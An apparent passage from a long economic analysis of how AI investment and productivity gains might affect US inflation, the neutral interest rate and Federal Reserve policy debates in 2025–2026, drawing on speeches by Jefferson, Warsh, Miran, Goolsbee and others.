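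Barr noted that other studies find much smaller or larger gains. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of no more than about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. Barr attributed the wide range of estimates to different assumptions about how quickly AI improves and how quickly businesses adopt it.

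I would expect the lowest estimates to look too low by now.

The experiments behind such estimates mostly tested AI assistants that helped people write, code or answer customers, but AI can now complete much longer tasks without help. The estimates also start from existing tasks, so they can miss the benefit of AI speeding up research, which Barr thought might be larger.

But large productivity gains in some industries can have a modest effect on the whole economy. Musalem pointed to an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half producing software and half providing care. Each produces one unit, and people always want equal amounts of the two. If AI doubles what a software worker can produce, only 33 people need to produce software, and the other 67 provide care. Total output rises from 100 to 133, a gain of 33 percent. Another doubling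 adds only 20 percent, because by then most people work in care, where productivity hasn't changed. AI would have to improve care work too, or people would have to want much more software, for the gains to stay large.

The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* reports that most economy-wide studies have so far found little evidence that AI has significantly affected productivity. Musalem also thought the gains were clearer in particular occupations than in national data.

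### Spending first, capacity later

Jefferson's main point about inflation was that AI raises demand before it raises supply. A company that starts building a data center needs electricians, concrete and power equipment right away. Some of those electricians would otherwise have wired apartments, so builders compete for them and wages rise. It may be several years before an insurance office uses the data center to settle more claims. In the meantime, spending grows more than output, which can push up prices.

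Jefferson said this could raise inflation temporarily unless monetary policy offset it. Musalem compared AI to what economists call a *news shock*, in which good news about the future makes people spend more today. He added that rising AI share prices had made households wealthier, which also encouraged them to spend.

The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that the five biggest investors in AI data centers spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion by 2027. Total private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion a year. Yet private investment as a share of GDP has been roughly flat since 2018, because housing's share has fallen.

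Flat total investment is weak evidence that AI is putting little pressure on the economy or that rate cuts would be safe. High interest rates are part of the reason people are building fewer homes. If the Fed cut rates and home building recovered while the data center boom continued, total investment could jump.

Imports are a better reason to think the pressure is smaller than the spending figures imply. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that AI investment did a lot to support demand in the first three quarters of 2025, but contributed less to GDP than the headline figures suggest because so much of the hardware came from abroad. A server made in Taiwan doesn't take up American factory workers' time, although the building that houses it still needs local electricians and a local power supply.

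In February, Jefferson did not think any of this required higher interest rates. He expected inflation to start falling again as the effect of tariffs faded, and thought strong productivity growth might help. Because the public still expected inflation to return to 2 percent in the long run, he saw "more leeway" to let supply develop without raising rates as a precaution.

By late May, Musalem thought long-run inflation expectations were creeping up, which would reduce that leeway. He wanted the Fed to restrain demand now and cut rates later if the productivity gains arrived. If the Fed instead tolerated inflation and the gains never came, inflation could stay high. His argument is reasonable when inflation is already above target. But keeping rates too high while waiting for those gains can put people out of work, and they may struggle to find new jobs when firms are hiring so little.

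### Why faster growth raises the neutral rate

Jefferson also said that a lasting increase in productivity growth would probably raise r*, "at least temporarily". Like Barr, he reasoned that households would save less and firms would invest more because each new machine would produce more. With less saving and more demand for loans, it takes a higher interest rate to keep spending in line with what the economy can produce.

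A standard formula describes the households' side of this:

r = ρ + θg

- **r** is the inflation-adjusted interest rate.
- **ρ** (rho) measures impatience, or how much people prefer having something this year to having it next year.
- **θ** (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone who consumes 1 percent more values an extra dollar about 1 percent less.
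- **g** is the yearly growth of consumption per person. In the long run, it roughly equals labor productivity growth if hours worked per person stay the same.

To derive the formula, suppose a household consumes C₀ this year and C₁ next year. An extra dollar is worth C₀ to the power of −θ this year. If the household saves the dollar, it has 1 + r dollars next year, each worth C₁ to the power of −θ, and it discounts the total by 1 + ρ because it is impatient. It has no reason to save more or less when the two options are equally good:

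C₀^(−θ) = (1 + r) × C₁^(−θ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

Consumption grows at rate g, so C₁ = (1 + g) × C₀. Substituting this and rearranging gives:

(1 + g)^θ = (1 + r) ÷ (1 + ρ)

When the rates are small, the left side is about 1 + θg and the right side is about 1 + r − ρ, so r is about ρ + θg.

Productivity growth of 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 percent raises g by 0.7 points. The neutral rate, r*, then rises by 0.7 points if θ is 1 and by 0.35 points if θ is 0.5. In the Taylor rule, the policy rate rises one for one with the neutral rate, so it would rise by the equivalent of almost three increases of a quarter point if θ is 1, and between one and two if θ is 0.5.

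The same formula can convert the AI forecasts into changes in r*. In a standard growth model where capital receives 40 percent of income, a gain in total factor productivity growth eventually raises labor productivity growth by that gain divided by 0.6, because firms also add equipment. The table assumes that the gains last and that people expect them to.

| Forecast for AI | Total factor productivity growth | Labor productivity growth | r* if θ = 1 | r* if θ = 0.5 |
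|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's upper limit | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Low end of Barr's range | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| High end of Barr's range | +0.9 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.75 |

AI could raise the neutral rate by an amount too small to notice or by as much as 1.5 percentage points. It could also have no effect on the rate, even if it is very useful. Barr noted that the gains from older inventions fade, so the economy may need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual pace.

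The effect of growth on r* also depends on which industry is growing. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, notes that technology makes up about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption. Since r* depends more on consumption growth, a technology boom may raise it less than you would expect from the output figures. She still thinks AI is pushing r* up in the short and medium run.

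The formula also explains changes in r* better than its level. Even with no impatience, θ = 1 and growth of 2.2 percent give an r of 2.2 percent, about twice the usual estimates of r* in 2026. Other forces must be holding r* down, perhaps including an aging population and the inequality that Cook discussed.

### What people expect

Because saving depends on expected growth, r* can move in different directions after the same increase in productivity. Suppose productivity has just jumped by 4 percent:

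- If people expect the gain to fade, they expect lower incomes later and save more now. r* falls.
- If they expect productivity to stay at its new level but grow at the old rate, r* ends up where it started.
- If they expect productivity to keep growing faster than before, they save less and r* rises.

Musalem thought the productivity recovery since the pandemic was closer to the first two cases. It came mostly from automation and giving workers more equipment, and he did not expect the faster growth to last very long. This weakens the case for adding the full 0.7 points to r*.

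At the same conference in Iceland, New York Fed President John Williams considered how the economy responds when trend productivity growth changes (Williams, 2026, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*). Reuters reported him as saying that people are slow to notice such a change, so at first the economy behaves as if an increase were temporary. Costs would fall before households started spending in anticipation of higher pay, and the Fed might have room for lower rates in the meantime.

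With AI, expectations of productivity seem to have risen before productivity itself. Investors and technology companies are already spending in anticipation of gains that hardly show up in the national data, and this spending puts upward pressure on rates now. Households' effect on rates is less clear, because people who worry that AI will take their jobs may save more while the owners of AI shares spend more.

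### A loose link in practice

Historical data give little support to the idea that real interest rates follow productivity growth. Lunsford (2017), in *Productivity Growth and Real Interest Rates in the Long Run*, compared US total factor productivity growth with inflation-adjusted short-term interest rates from 1914 to 2016. He averaged both over 10, 15 and 20 years to remove ordinary booms and recessions. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together and −1 means they always move in opposite directions.

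| Averaged over | 1914–2016 | 1948–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.52 | −0.04 |
| 15 years | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| 20 years | −0.61 | −0.49 |

The formula predicts positive correlations, but all six are negative. Smoothing the data differently, Lunsford found correlations close to zero for the period since 1948. *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2019) used data going back mostly to 1890 and again found no positive correlation with productivity.

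These results don't disprove Jefferson's argument. The data cover actual interest rates, which can be far from r* for years. Real rates were low around the Second World War, when productivity grew quickly, and high in the 1980s, when productivity grew slowly and the Fed was fighting inflation. The period since 1948 also contains only about seven separate decades. For the 10-year averages, the margin of error runs from −0.48 to 0.41, so a moderate positive link is still possible.

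But the results are a good reason to doubt any precise figure for how much AI will raise r*. Some estimates of r* can't remove that doubt, because they come from models built on the assumption that r* rises with growth. Lunsford cites the widely used model by Thomas Laubach and John Williams as an example. If the r* estimate from such a model rises after productivity growth speeds up, part of the increase comes from that assumption.

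Other forces may matter as much as productivity. Lunsford and West found that real rates tend to be higher when total hours worked grow quickly, and lower when more of the population is between 40 and 64, an age when people save a lot. Hours worked in the United States have grown only 0.4 percent a year since late 2019. If the historical pattern holds, this slow growth could offset some of the upward pressure from AI on rates.

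Barr had already raised his long-run estimate of r* "modestly" in 2025 because of higher productivity. A modest change seems about right, because the theory gives a plausible reason for r* to rise but nobody knows how much of the recent productivity growth will last.

### Jefferson in November 2026

Jefferson returned to the subject in San Diego on November 13, in *New technology, old questions* (Jefferson, 2026). He said AI could increase what the economy can produce "substantially but gradually", according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He still considered the size and timing of the gains uncertain, but now said demand from AI investment was already straining resources and adding to price pressure.

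Jefferson was blunter six days later, at a conference hosted by Brazil's central bank and the International Monetary Fund. "Currently, the AI buildout is exerting upward pressure on demand and inflation," he said (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He said productivity gains might lower inflation, but only "in the future", and he gave no date.

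In February, Jefferson said that AI demand could raise inflation, and he hoped that strong productivity growth would help bring inflation down that year. By November, he thought AI demand was already raising inflation, while AI was not yet helping to lower it. He had described this order of events in February. Productivity growth had not picked up further while AI investment kept rising, which fit his change of emphasis.

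The change makes AI a stronger argument against rate cuts in the near term. How much of the inflation came from AI is still unclear, since tariffs and energy had also pushed up prices in 2026. Jefferson did not say in his prepared remarks in Brazil where he thought interest rates should go. The policy rate was then 3.75 to 4 percent, a quarter point higher than when he spoke in February, and investors expected another quarter-point increase in December.

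## Kevin Warsh and Stephen Miran for lower rates, Austan Goolsbee against

Jefferson expected AI to raise spending first and the economy's capacity later. Kevin Warsh thought it would raise capacity much more than spending, and that the Fed might cut rates too late if it waited for official statistics to show the gain. He made this case in late 2025, when he held no position at the Fed. He had been a governor from 2006 to 2011 and, according to The Stanford Review, left partly because he objected to the Fed's growing bond holdings. He then managed investments and taught at Stanford. Trump chose him for chair in January 2026, but he could not vote on interest rates until he took office in May.

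Governor Stephen Miran, who could vote on rates, made a similar argument. Austan Goolsbee also believed that AI could make the economy much more productive, but thought this was a poor reason to cut rates in early 2026 and might even be a reason to raise them.

### Why AI might allow lower rates

In a *Wall Street Journal* article in November 2025, Warsh wrote that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", meaning it would slow the rise in prices. He wanted the Fed to drop the "dogma" that inflation comes from too much growth and from workers earning too much. *Reforming the Federal Reserve* (Hetzel, 2026) quotes the article at length.

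Suppose, for example, that a tax preparer earns $40 an hour and completes two returns an hour, so each return costs $20 in labor. If AI lets the preparer complete two and a half returns an hour, the cost falls to $16. Competing firms can then cut their fees or raise them more slowly. If this happens across much of the economy, inflation falls and the Fed has room to lower interest rates.

Warsh expected pay to rise too. "Productivity gains are the predecessor to wage gains," he said in a December 2025 interview with Sadi Khan, the head of Aven Financial (GlobeSt, 2026). But higher pay would eventually end the disinflation. If the preparer's pay rises to $50 an hour, a return costs $20 again. AI therefore lowers inflation mainly after productivity speeds up and before pay catches up. Firms may also keep some of the savings as profit instead of lowering prices.

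Warsh thought the Fed had to act before it was sure. He said, in remarks that Hetzel also quotes, that a policymaker who waits for official data to show that the economy can grow by 3 percent a year instead of 2 is "going to be late easing". His argument has some merit. If inflation falls from 3 to 2 percent and the policy rate stays at 3.6 percent, the inflation-adjusted rate rises from 0.6 to 1.6 percent, which tightens policy even though the Fed hasn't changed its rate.

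The difference between 2 and 3 percent growth matters, but it doesn't automatically make room for rate cuts. Warsh wrote that inflation comes from the government spending and printing too much money. In line with that view, one can treat inflation as the growth of total spending minus the growth of output. In 2025, output grew by about 2 percent and prices by about 3 percent, so total spending grew by about 5 percent.

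| Case | Growth of spending | Growth of output | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly 2025 | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| AI raises output growth, spending growth unchanged | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| AI raises output growth, rate cuts raise spending growth | 6% | 3% | 3% |

In the second case, AI brings inflation down to the Fed's target. In the third, the Fed responds with cuts that speed up spending, and inflation is back at 3 percent. The extra point of growth can lower inflation or offset faster spending, but not both. Since inflation began a point too high, even Warsh's optimistic figure would leave no room for faster spending until inflation fell. Cuts would still make sense if spending were otherwise going to slow.

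Hetzel reaches a similar conclusion from the Fed's record in the 1980s and 1990s. He thinks the Fed kept prices stable in those years by keeping forecasts of total spending growth in line with the economy's potential growth. If AI set off an investment boom, he thinks the Fed should watch for late deliveries, shrinking inventories and rising orders, and raise rates before inflation appeared. He calls the assumption that AI should lead to lower rates "unwarranted". But he assumes that any unemployment AI causes would be structural. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, some of it is slack, which would make Hetzel's rate increases more harmful.

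The evidence for 3 percent growth was also thin. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* noted that labor productivity had grown at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, but asked whether this was a lasting change or a blip in noisy data. It now looks more like a blip, since productivity growth slowed over the next two quarters, as Musalem pointed out.

### Miran's votes

Miran joined the Board in September 2025 from the White House, where he had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers. He dissented at each of his first four meetings. In September, October and December he wanted a half-point cut when the majority chose a quarter-point, and in January he wanted a quarter-point cut when the majority left rates unchanged.

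By February, Miran and Warsh were both saying that the productivity surge was solid enough to justify looser policy, according to Reuters' *Fed's Goolsbee*. But Miran's first major speech as a governor, in September 2025, based the case for lower rates on immigration and tariffs. He argued that lower immigration and revenue from tariffs had reduced the neutral rate, since slower population growth reduces the need for new investment and tariff revenue reduces government borrowing. He concluded that the policy rate should be around 2.5 percent. That argument doesn't depend on AI, so his early dissents are weak evidence of how much weight he gave to AI.

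Miran's approach has an advantage over Warsh's. If the neutral rate (r*) has fallen, a given policy rate restrains the economy more than officials think, and a cut only removes the extra restraint. The Roosevelt Institute's *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates* recommends that Warsh frame his case this way, because the FOMC already thinks in terms of r*. But Barr, Jefferson and Cook all expected the AI boom to raise r*, at least for a while.

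### What Greenspan saw

Warsh said he was following the example of Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise said the country was in the "nascent stages of a productivity boom, not unlike the 1990s", according to Crypto News Navigator.

In 1996, unemployment was about 5.5 percent. Many economists thought inflation would pick up if unemployment fell any further, and some of Greenspan's colleagues wanted to raise rates. Official productivity growth was slow, but Greenspan suspected the figures were wrong because they didn't match what companies were reporting. Suppose pay rises by 4 percent and productivity by 1 percent. The labor cost of each product then rises by about 3 percent, so a company that raises its prices by only 2 percent should see its profit margins shrink. Companies were buying a lot of computers, pay was rising and inflation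 was low, yet profits were strong. The simplest explanation was that workers were producing more than the statistics showed, and later data confirmed this.

The FOMC then did the following:

| Period | Change in the policy rate | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Cut by 0.25 points | 5.25% |
| March 1997 | Raised by 0.25 points | 5.5% |
| September to November 1998 | Cut by 0.75 points | 4.75% |
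| June to November 1999 | Raised by 0.75 points | 5.5% |
| February to May 2000 | Raised by 1 point | 6.5% |

Greenspan's patience worked well for several years. The Fed raised rates only once between early 1996 and mid-1999, unemployment fell to about 4 percent, and inflation excluding food and energy stayed at or below about 2 percent. The Fed cut rates in 1998 mainly in response to a financial crisis, after Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed.

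The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares peaked in March 2000 and lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. A mild recession began in March 2001. Connolly argues in The International Economy that Greenspan and Warsh both misunderstood the order in which the effects of new technology arrive. Greenspan was right about productivity, but investors who had paid for far more growth than they got still lost money.

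Other factors besides productivity also helped keep inflation low in the late 1990s. Oil was very cheap in 1998, a strong dollar made imports cheaper, and the federal budget moved into surplus. In the spring of 2026, tariffs and an oil shock were raising prices and the government was running large deficits, as the Hoover Institution (2026) noted in its account of a monetary policy conference that May. With the same productivity gain, inflation would probably have been higher in 2026 than in 1996.

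Greenspan could see that inflation was low, and he inferred that productivity was better than the official figures showed. Warsh, by contrast, was predicting low inflation in early 2026, when the official figures already showed a pickup in productivity but inflation was still near 3 percent.

### "It really isn't the same situation"

Goolsbee first replied to Warsh and Miran on February 23, when he spoke to journalists the day before his speech at the Washington conference. He said "it really isn't the same situation" as Greenspan's, because Greenspan had only delayed rate increases, whereas the question in 2026 was whether to cut rates when inflation had been above target for years.

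Warsh's account of the 1990s supports this. Crypto News Navigator quotes him praising Greenspan for seeing that "we weren't in a position where we needed to raise rates". That is a good argument against raising rates, but a further argument is needed to justify cutting them.

Comparing the level of rates instead of the direction of the last move makes the comparison with Greenspan worse for Warsh. A defender of Warsh could argue, correctly in principle, that the level matters more, because a central bank that refuses to cut when policy is too tight makes the same mistake as one that raises rates too early. Greenspan did cut in January 1996. But he was holding rates near neutral with inflation low. The policy rate was 5.25 percent and inflation was about 2 percent, so the inflation-adjusted rate was about 3.25 percent, when estimates of the neutral rate, r*, ranged from 2.5 to 4 percent. Warsh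 wanted to take rates below neutral with inflation high. In February 2026 the inflation-adjusted rate was around 0.6 percent and estimates of r* were about 1 percent.

Goolsbee's other objection was that people might start spending the gains before they existed. "You can overheat the economy easily," he said, if policy relies on investments that then fall short of forecasts. Companies would be left with equipment they didn't need, and a regular downturn would follow. He saw early signs of strain in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. "Nobody can hire an HVAC person," he said, after employers there told him that data centers had taken the technicians who install heating and air conditioning.

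One town's shortage of technicians is not inflation, though, and Warsh would probably have said so. At his confirmation hearing in April, he distinguished a change in some prices, which happens all the time in a market economy, from a general rise in prices. If builders in Cedar Rapids pay more for technicians and have less to spend on other things, some prices rise and others fall. The shortage leads to inflation when total spending is high enough for everyone to pay more.

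Warsh wanted to measure the general rise in prices with *trimmed averages*, which leave out the largest price changes in either direction. Suppose five equally important prices change by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 percent. The ordinary average is 4 percent, but without the 1 and the 12 it is about 2.3 percent. Warsh said these measures were still too high but were trending favorably. They are a sensible way to filter out one-off shocks such as a jump in the price of beef. They support his case for lower rates less if price increases are widespread, and Goolsbee's main worry was the 3.3 percent rise across services other than housing.

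Goolsbee had voted against the December 2025 cut, but in February he thought "several more" cuts might be appropriate by the end of 2026. He expected the effect of tariffs to fade and thought the Supreme Court's ruling against many of them could speed this up. He wanted to see inflation falling before more cuts, and he noticed that forecasters kept pushing back the date when the fall would begin.

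There was probably little harm in waiting for that proof. New inflation figures come out every month, so the Fed could have started cutting rates soon after inflation fell. Unemployment was also fairly stable. Warsh's warning about cutting too late would have been stronger if the labor market had been deteriorating quickly.

### How much of 2025's growth came from data centers?

In his February 24 speech, Goolsbee said he thought consumers had been the main source of US economic growth. Their inflation-adjusted spending had risen at an annual rate of almost 3 percent in the second half of 2025. Many commentators instead attributed most of the growth to data centers and said the rest of the economy was barely growing. If they were right, the end of the AI boom could cause a recession, and the Fed might want to cut rates as insurance.

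He gave two reasons why AI's share was smaller than people thought. Other industries would have done better without the boom, because they would have paid less for land, computer chips and electricians. Companies also imported much of the equipment. Buying $100 million of foreign servers raises investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to GDP.

He cited a Fed staff paper for the size of this effect. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses records of individual construction projects to estimate how much companies would spend and when. About a third of planned data centers are never built, so the estimate is an average of 1,000 simulations, each with a different set of abandoned projects. In that average, yearly investment rose from $58 billion at the end of 2024 to $179 billion at the end of 2025.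 That $121 billion increase is about 0.4 percent of a $30 trillion economy.

The adjustment for imports is simple:

domestic share = 0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.44

Brandsaas and colleagues assumed that buildings account for 30 percent of the spending and are entirely domestic, and that the other 70 percent is equipment, 80 percent of which is imported. Domestic production therefore makes up 44 percent of the spending, which reduces the contribution from 0.41 percentage points to 0.18. Goolsbee therefore reported the paper correctly when he said that the net contribution was less than two-tenths of a point and less than half of the original figure.

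The result depends on the paper's "ballpark" estimate of how much of the equipment was imported. The net contribution would be 0.24 points if only 60 percent came from abroad, and 0.15 points if 90 percent did. Either figure is a small part of the growth in total spending, which was roughly 5 percent.

The more important limits are that the figures for late 2025 are simulations based on plans known in September, and that they cover only data centers. They leave out, for example, specialized software and extra spending by people whose AI shares have gone up. Money and Banking's estimate of about one percentage point for computers, software and research is much larger partly because it covers much more.

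Brandsaas and colleagues forecast that data centers would add between 0.33 and 0.49 percentage points to growth in 2026 after subtracting imports, about two to three times as much as in 2025. A few very large projects could change these numbers a lot. The paper also mentions signs of strained supplies of land, labor, equipment and power, which fits with what employers told Goolsbee in Cedar Rapids.

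Goolsbee's accounting weakens his own argument. If data centers added less than 0.2 points to demand for American output, it is hard to see how they could overheat a $30 trillion economy. Shortages of particular workers can still be severe, because the domestic spending is concentrated in construction and in certain places. But for the whole economy to overheat, the boom would also have to raise spending indirectly, for example through share prices.

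In February, Goolsbee doubted that share prices were keeping consumer spending strong. He cited figures from 2000 to 2023 in which the top tenth of earners did only a quarter of the spending, and New York Fed data showing similar growth across income groups over the previous three years. If the top tenth does a quarter, the top fifth can hardly do much more than half, so the highest estimate Chen cited for that group, 65 percent, looks doubtful. Goolsbee's evidence made the economy look less dependent on AI, though it also suggested that the AI boom was adding less to inflation.

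### Warsh before the Senate

Warsh gave a similar estimate at his Senate Banking Committee confirmation hearing on April 21, guessing that building data centers would raise demand by "a few tenths of 1%", according to the transcript in Rev's *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*. He said AI's effect on what the economy can produce "could be considerably bigger". This was his best reply to the worry about overheating, and the Fed staff paper's demand figures support it.

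But he gave no figure for the effect on supply, didn't say when the gains would arrive, and left out the extra spending by households that expect to be richer. Suppose AI adds 0.4 points to demand this year and a full point to capacity each year from 2029. Warsh would be right that the effect on supply is larger, but the Fed would still face more inflation before then.

Warsh was more careful at the hearing than in his articles. "We don't know that. We can't bank on that," he said of the gain in supply. Senator John Kennedy understood the case to be that AI makes companies so productive that they don't have to raise prices, so inflation isn't a problem and the Fed can cut rates. He asked whether Warsh believed that. "No, that is not how I would characterize the story on AI," Warsh replied. Kennedy cut him off before he could explain how he would characterize it.

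Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked what would happen to policy if the productivity surge didn't come. Warsh answered that interest rates take a long time to work, so the Fed has to make informed judgments and correct them quickly when they are wrong. He said a decision could take six to twelve months to reach the economy. That delay makes quick correction harder, because a mistaken cut might do much of its damage before anyone recognized the mistake. Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, supported some of Warsh's other plans for the Fed but warned that his confidence in AI could lead to premature cuts.

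Warsh was also less sure about jobs than about output. Like Cook, he expected AI to create occupations that nobody can imagine today, but he said the delay before they appeared had to be "central to the Fed's thinking". He did not discuss whether rate cuts would help people who lost their jobs in the meantime.

Warsh also had an argument for lower rates that didn't depend on AI. The Fed owned about $6.7 trillion of assets, mostly government bonds and mortgage securities. Buying them had pushed down long-term interest rates, and Warsh thought this mainly helped people who already owned financial assets. If the Fed reduced its holdings, long-term rates would tend to rise. A lower policy rate could offset the effect on the economy, so cutting it would not necessarily loosen policy overall.

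The plan would be slow, though. Warsh told the senators that a problem that took 18 years to create could not be fixed in "18 minutes". At the Hoover conference, the Stanford economist Darrell Duffie explained that banks now need large deposits at the Fed to satisfy regulators and make payments. The Fed would have to reduce that need before it could shrink its holdings very far. The plan therefore gave little reason for a large rate cut in 2026.

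Several senators suspected that Warsh's real reason was political. Chris Van Hollen said Trump had called for a policy rate of 1 percent or lower within a year, and asked Warsh whether such a cut would push prices up. Warsh declined to answer, saying he didn't believe in announcing decisions in advance and that the effect would also depend on the Fed's bond holdings. He testified that Trump had never asked him to commit to rate cuts. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, thought Bessent, Miran and Warsh had settled on AI as their argument for cuts because it sounded more respectable than Trump's own reasons.

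Suspicion about Warsh's motives was understandable, because he had worried about inflation after the 2008 crisis, when unemployment was very high. He answered that his opinions change when the facts change. His motives don't determine whether his argument is right, but the argument would not justify an interest rate anywhere near 1 percent. Even if AI brought inflation down to exactly 2 percent, the Taylor rule would still give a rate of 3 percent, as it did with Waller's assumptions.

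### A boom that everyone expects

Goolsbee went further at two conferences in California on May 6 and 8, 2026, arguing that faster productivity growth can call for lower or higher rates, depending on whether people expect it. He had been optimistic about productivity for longer than most of his colleagues. In an earlier talk at Stanford, he attributed much of the recent improvement to AI and said there was more to come, according to SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute. He also said of inflation, "I think we slayed that dragon", which may help explain why he later wanted proof before cutting rates.

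He used a standard model of the economy in which households plan ahead. In that model, an unexpected rise in productivity lowers inflation, so the Fed can lower rates. An expected rise works like the news shock that Musalem described, and the Fed has to raise rates. Reuters (2026) quoted him as saying that "the bigger the hype," the more rates would need to rise.

Surveys that Goolsbee cited put the expected gain from AI at about one percentage point a year for ten years, which would make incomes about 10 percent higher than otherwise. As a rough illustration, suppose households spend 2 percent more today because they expect this gain. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so demand rises by about 1.3 percent of GDP while capacity stays the same. With Taylor's weight of one half on the output gap, the policy rate should rise by nearly 0.7 percentage points, or almost three quarter-point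 increases, even if inflation has not changed.

Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) summed up the disagreement as whether 2026 was more like 1995 or 1999. Few people had noticed the productivity boom in 1995, but by 1999 everyone was talking about it, share prices were soaring, and the Fed was raising rates. 2026 looks much more like 1999 by this measure, because businesses and investors were, if anything, more certain about AI than they had been about the internet.

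The 1999 rate increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because they only reversed the emergency cuts of 1998. The 2000 increases fit Goolsbee's argument better, because by then Greenspan was telling Congress that higher productivity had raised share prices and encouraged people to spend more than the economy could yet produce. Warsh can cite Greenspan too, but only from the early part of the boom.

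Goolsbee's model is weakest for households. People who expect to be 10 percent richer should be cheerful, but he had said in February that consumer sentiment was depressed. People who fear for their jobs may also save more. Sentiment does not reliably predict spending, and the Chicago Fed had found that including it made recent spending forecasts worse. Still, the model fits companies and shareholders, who were clearly acting on high expectations, better than it fits a typical worker.

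Goolsbee also appears inconsistent in warning the Fed against cutting rates on the basis of expected productivity gains and then recommending increases on the same basis. He could answer that the increases would respond to spending that was already happening. The Fed can measure orders, construction and hiring without knowing whether AI will raise productivity as much as expected, whereas Warsh's cuts required the Fed to forecast those gains correctly.

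It is harder to decide how soon to act. In the model, a central bank that waits for inflation to appear has to raise rates by more later. But households in such a model know what is coming, unlike real ones. In the discussion at the Hoover Institution, Goolsbee agreed that uncertainty about AI might be a reason to wait until its effects were visible. That weakens the case for an early cut as much as the case for an early increase.

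## The January minutes, Jerome Powell, Mary Daly and Neel Kashkari

Most of the FOMC also preferred to wait in early 2026, though AI was only a small part of the reason. The committee publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting, summarizing the discussion without naming speakers. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for January came out on February 18, six days before Cook's speech. AI comes up in the passages on hiring, growth and share prices, but not in those on where interest rates should go.

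The same is true of the March meeting. Neither summary includes Cook's argument that AI could raise unemployment without creating slack, or Barr and Jefferson's argument that it could raise the neutral rate. Someone may still have made these points at the meetings, but the Fed waits about five years to publish full transcripts.

### From January to March

In January, the Fed's staff had slightly raised their estimate of potential output but still expected the economy to grow faster than its potential through 2028. They attributed this to fading tariff effects, fiscal policy and favorable financial conditions. They thought unemployment would fall below the natural rate by the end of 2026 and stay there. AI may have contributed indirectly to the growth forecast, because the staff thought high share prices, which are part of financial conditions, partly reflected hopes for technology companies'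 profits.

This forecast was an argument against cutting rates. If unemployment is half a point below the natural rate, the Taylor rule gives a policy rate half a point higher. But the staff revised the forecast seven weeks later. According to the March edition of the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), they now expected growth roughly in line with potential, and unemployment slightly above the natural rate until late 2027.

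The table compares what the committee's participants said about AI at the two meetings.

| Subject | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Several knew businesses that were cautious about hiring, partly because of AI | Many cited evidence that firms would delay or reduce hiring ahead of AI; a few said that AI layoffs were rare or that firms mostly used AI to help workers |
| Inflation | Several expected technology or regulatory changes to raise productivity and lower inflation | Several expected the same |
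| Growth | Several expected productivity gains to support growth | Most expected support from AI investment, financial conditions, government budgets or regulatory changes |
| Financial risks | Some discussed high AI share prices, the market's dependence on a few firms, and rising debt | No comments on AI |

The March discussion of hiring comes closest to Cook's subject, but participants treated AI as one of several risks to employment, not as a limit on what rate cuts can do. That makes sense if firms are only preparing for AI, because people who are out of work while employers wait are probably part of the economy's slack. If AI then takes over the work as expected, those jobs disappear and the unemployment becomes structural.

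Financial concerns about AI had also changed. In January, some participants worried that AI companies were overvalued, and a few wanted to watch how much of the construction relied on opaque private lending. By March, investors feared that AI would ruin other companies' businesses. Software shares fell, loans to software firms lost value, and investors asked for their money back from several private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system.

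Early in that period, these fears led investors to expect lower interest rates. Barr had argued that an AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for cuts, but he meant a boom in investment and productivity. If AI makes lenders nervous and existing firms cut spending, demand can weaken. Any effect on the March decision is hard to isolate because war in the Middle East then raised oil futures prices by about 50 percent, and investors began to expect higher rates.

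### How many is "several"?

The committee has 19 participants (AP, 2026). In the minutes, "participants" means all 19, and "members" means the 12 who vote. The minutes don't define "several" or "a few", but the votes help show what such terms mean. In January, "a couple" of participants wanted a cut, which matches the two dissenters, Miran and Waller, so "almost all" meant 17 of 19. In March, only Miran wanted a cut, so "almost all" meant 18.

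"Most" must mean at least ten. "Many" is presumably more than "several", and "several" more than "a few", but nobody outside the Fed can turn these words into exact numbers.

Words like "several" and "many" in the minutes are a rough guide to how often a point came up. They don't show who made it, whether that person could vote, or whether everyone else disagreed. If five people said productivity would lower inflation, the other 14 may have doubted it or talked about something else. The change from "several" to "many" on hiring is decent evidence that officials were paying more attention to AI. It doesn't mean many of them had changed their minds, because new business surveys may have prompted them to mention it.

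The word "or" also makes it unclear how many participants expected AI investment to support growth. In March, most expected support from at least one item on a list that included AI investment, so someone who mentioned only tax cuts would count toward "most".

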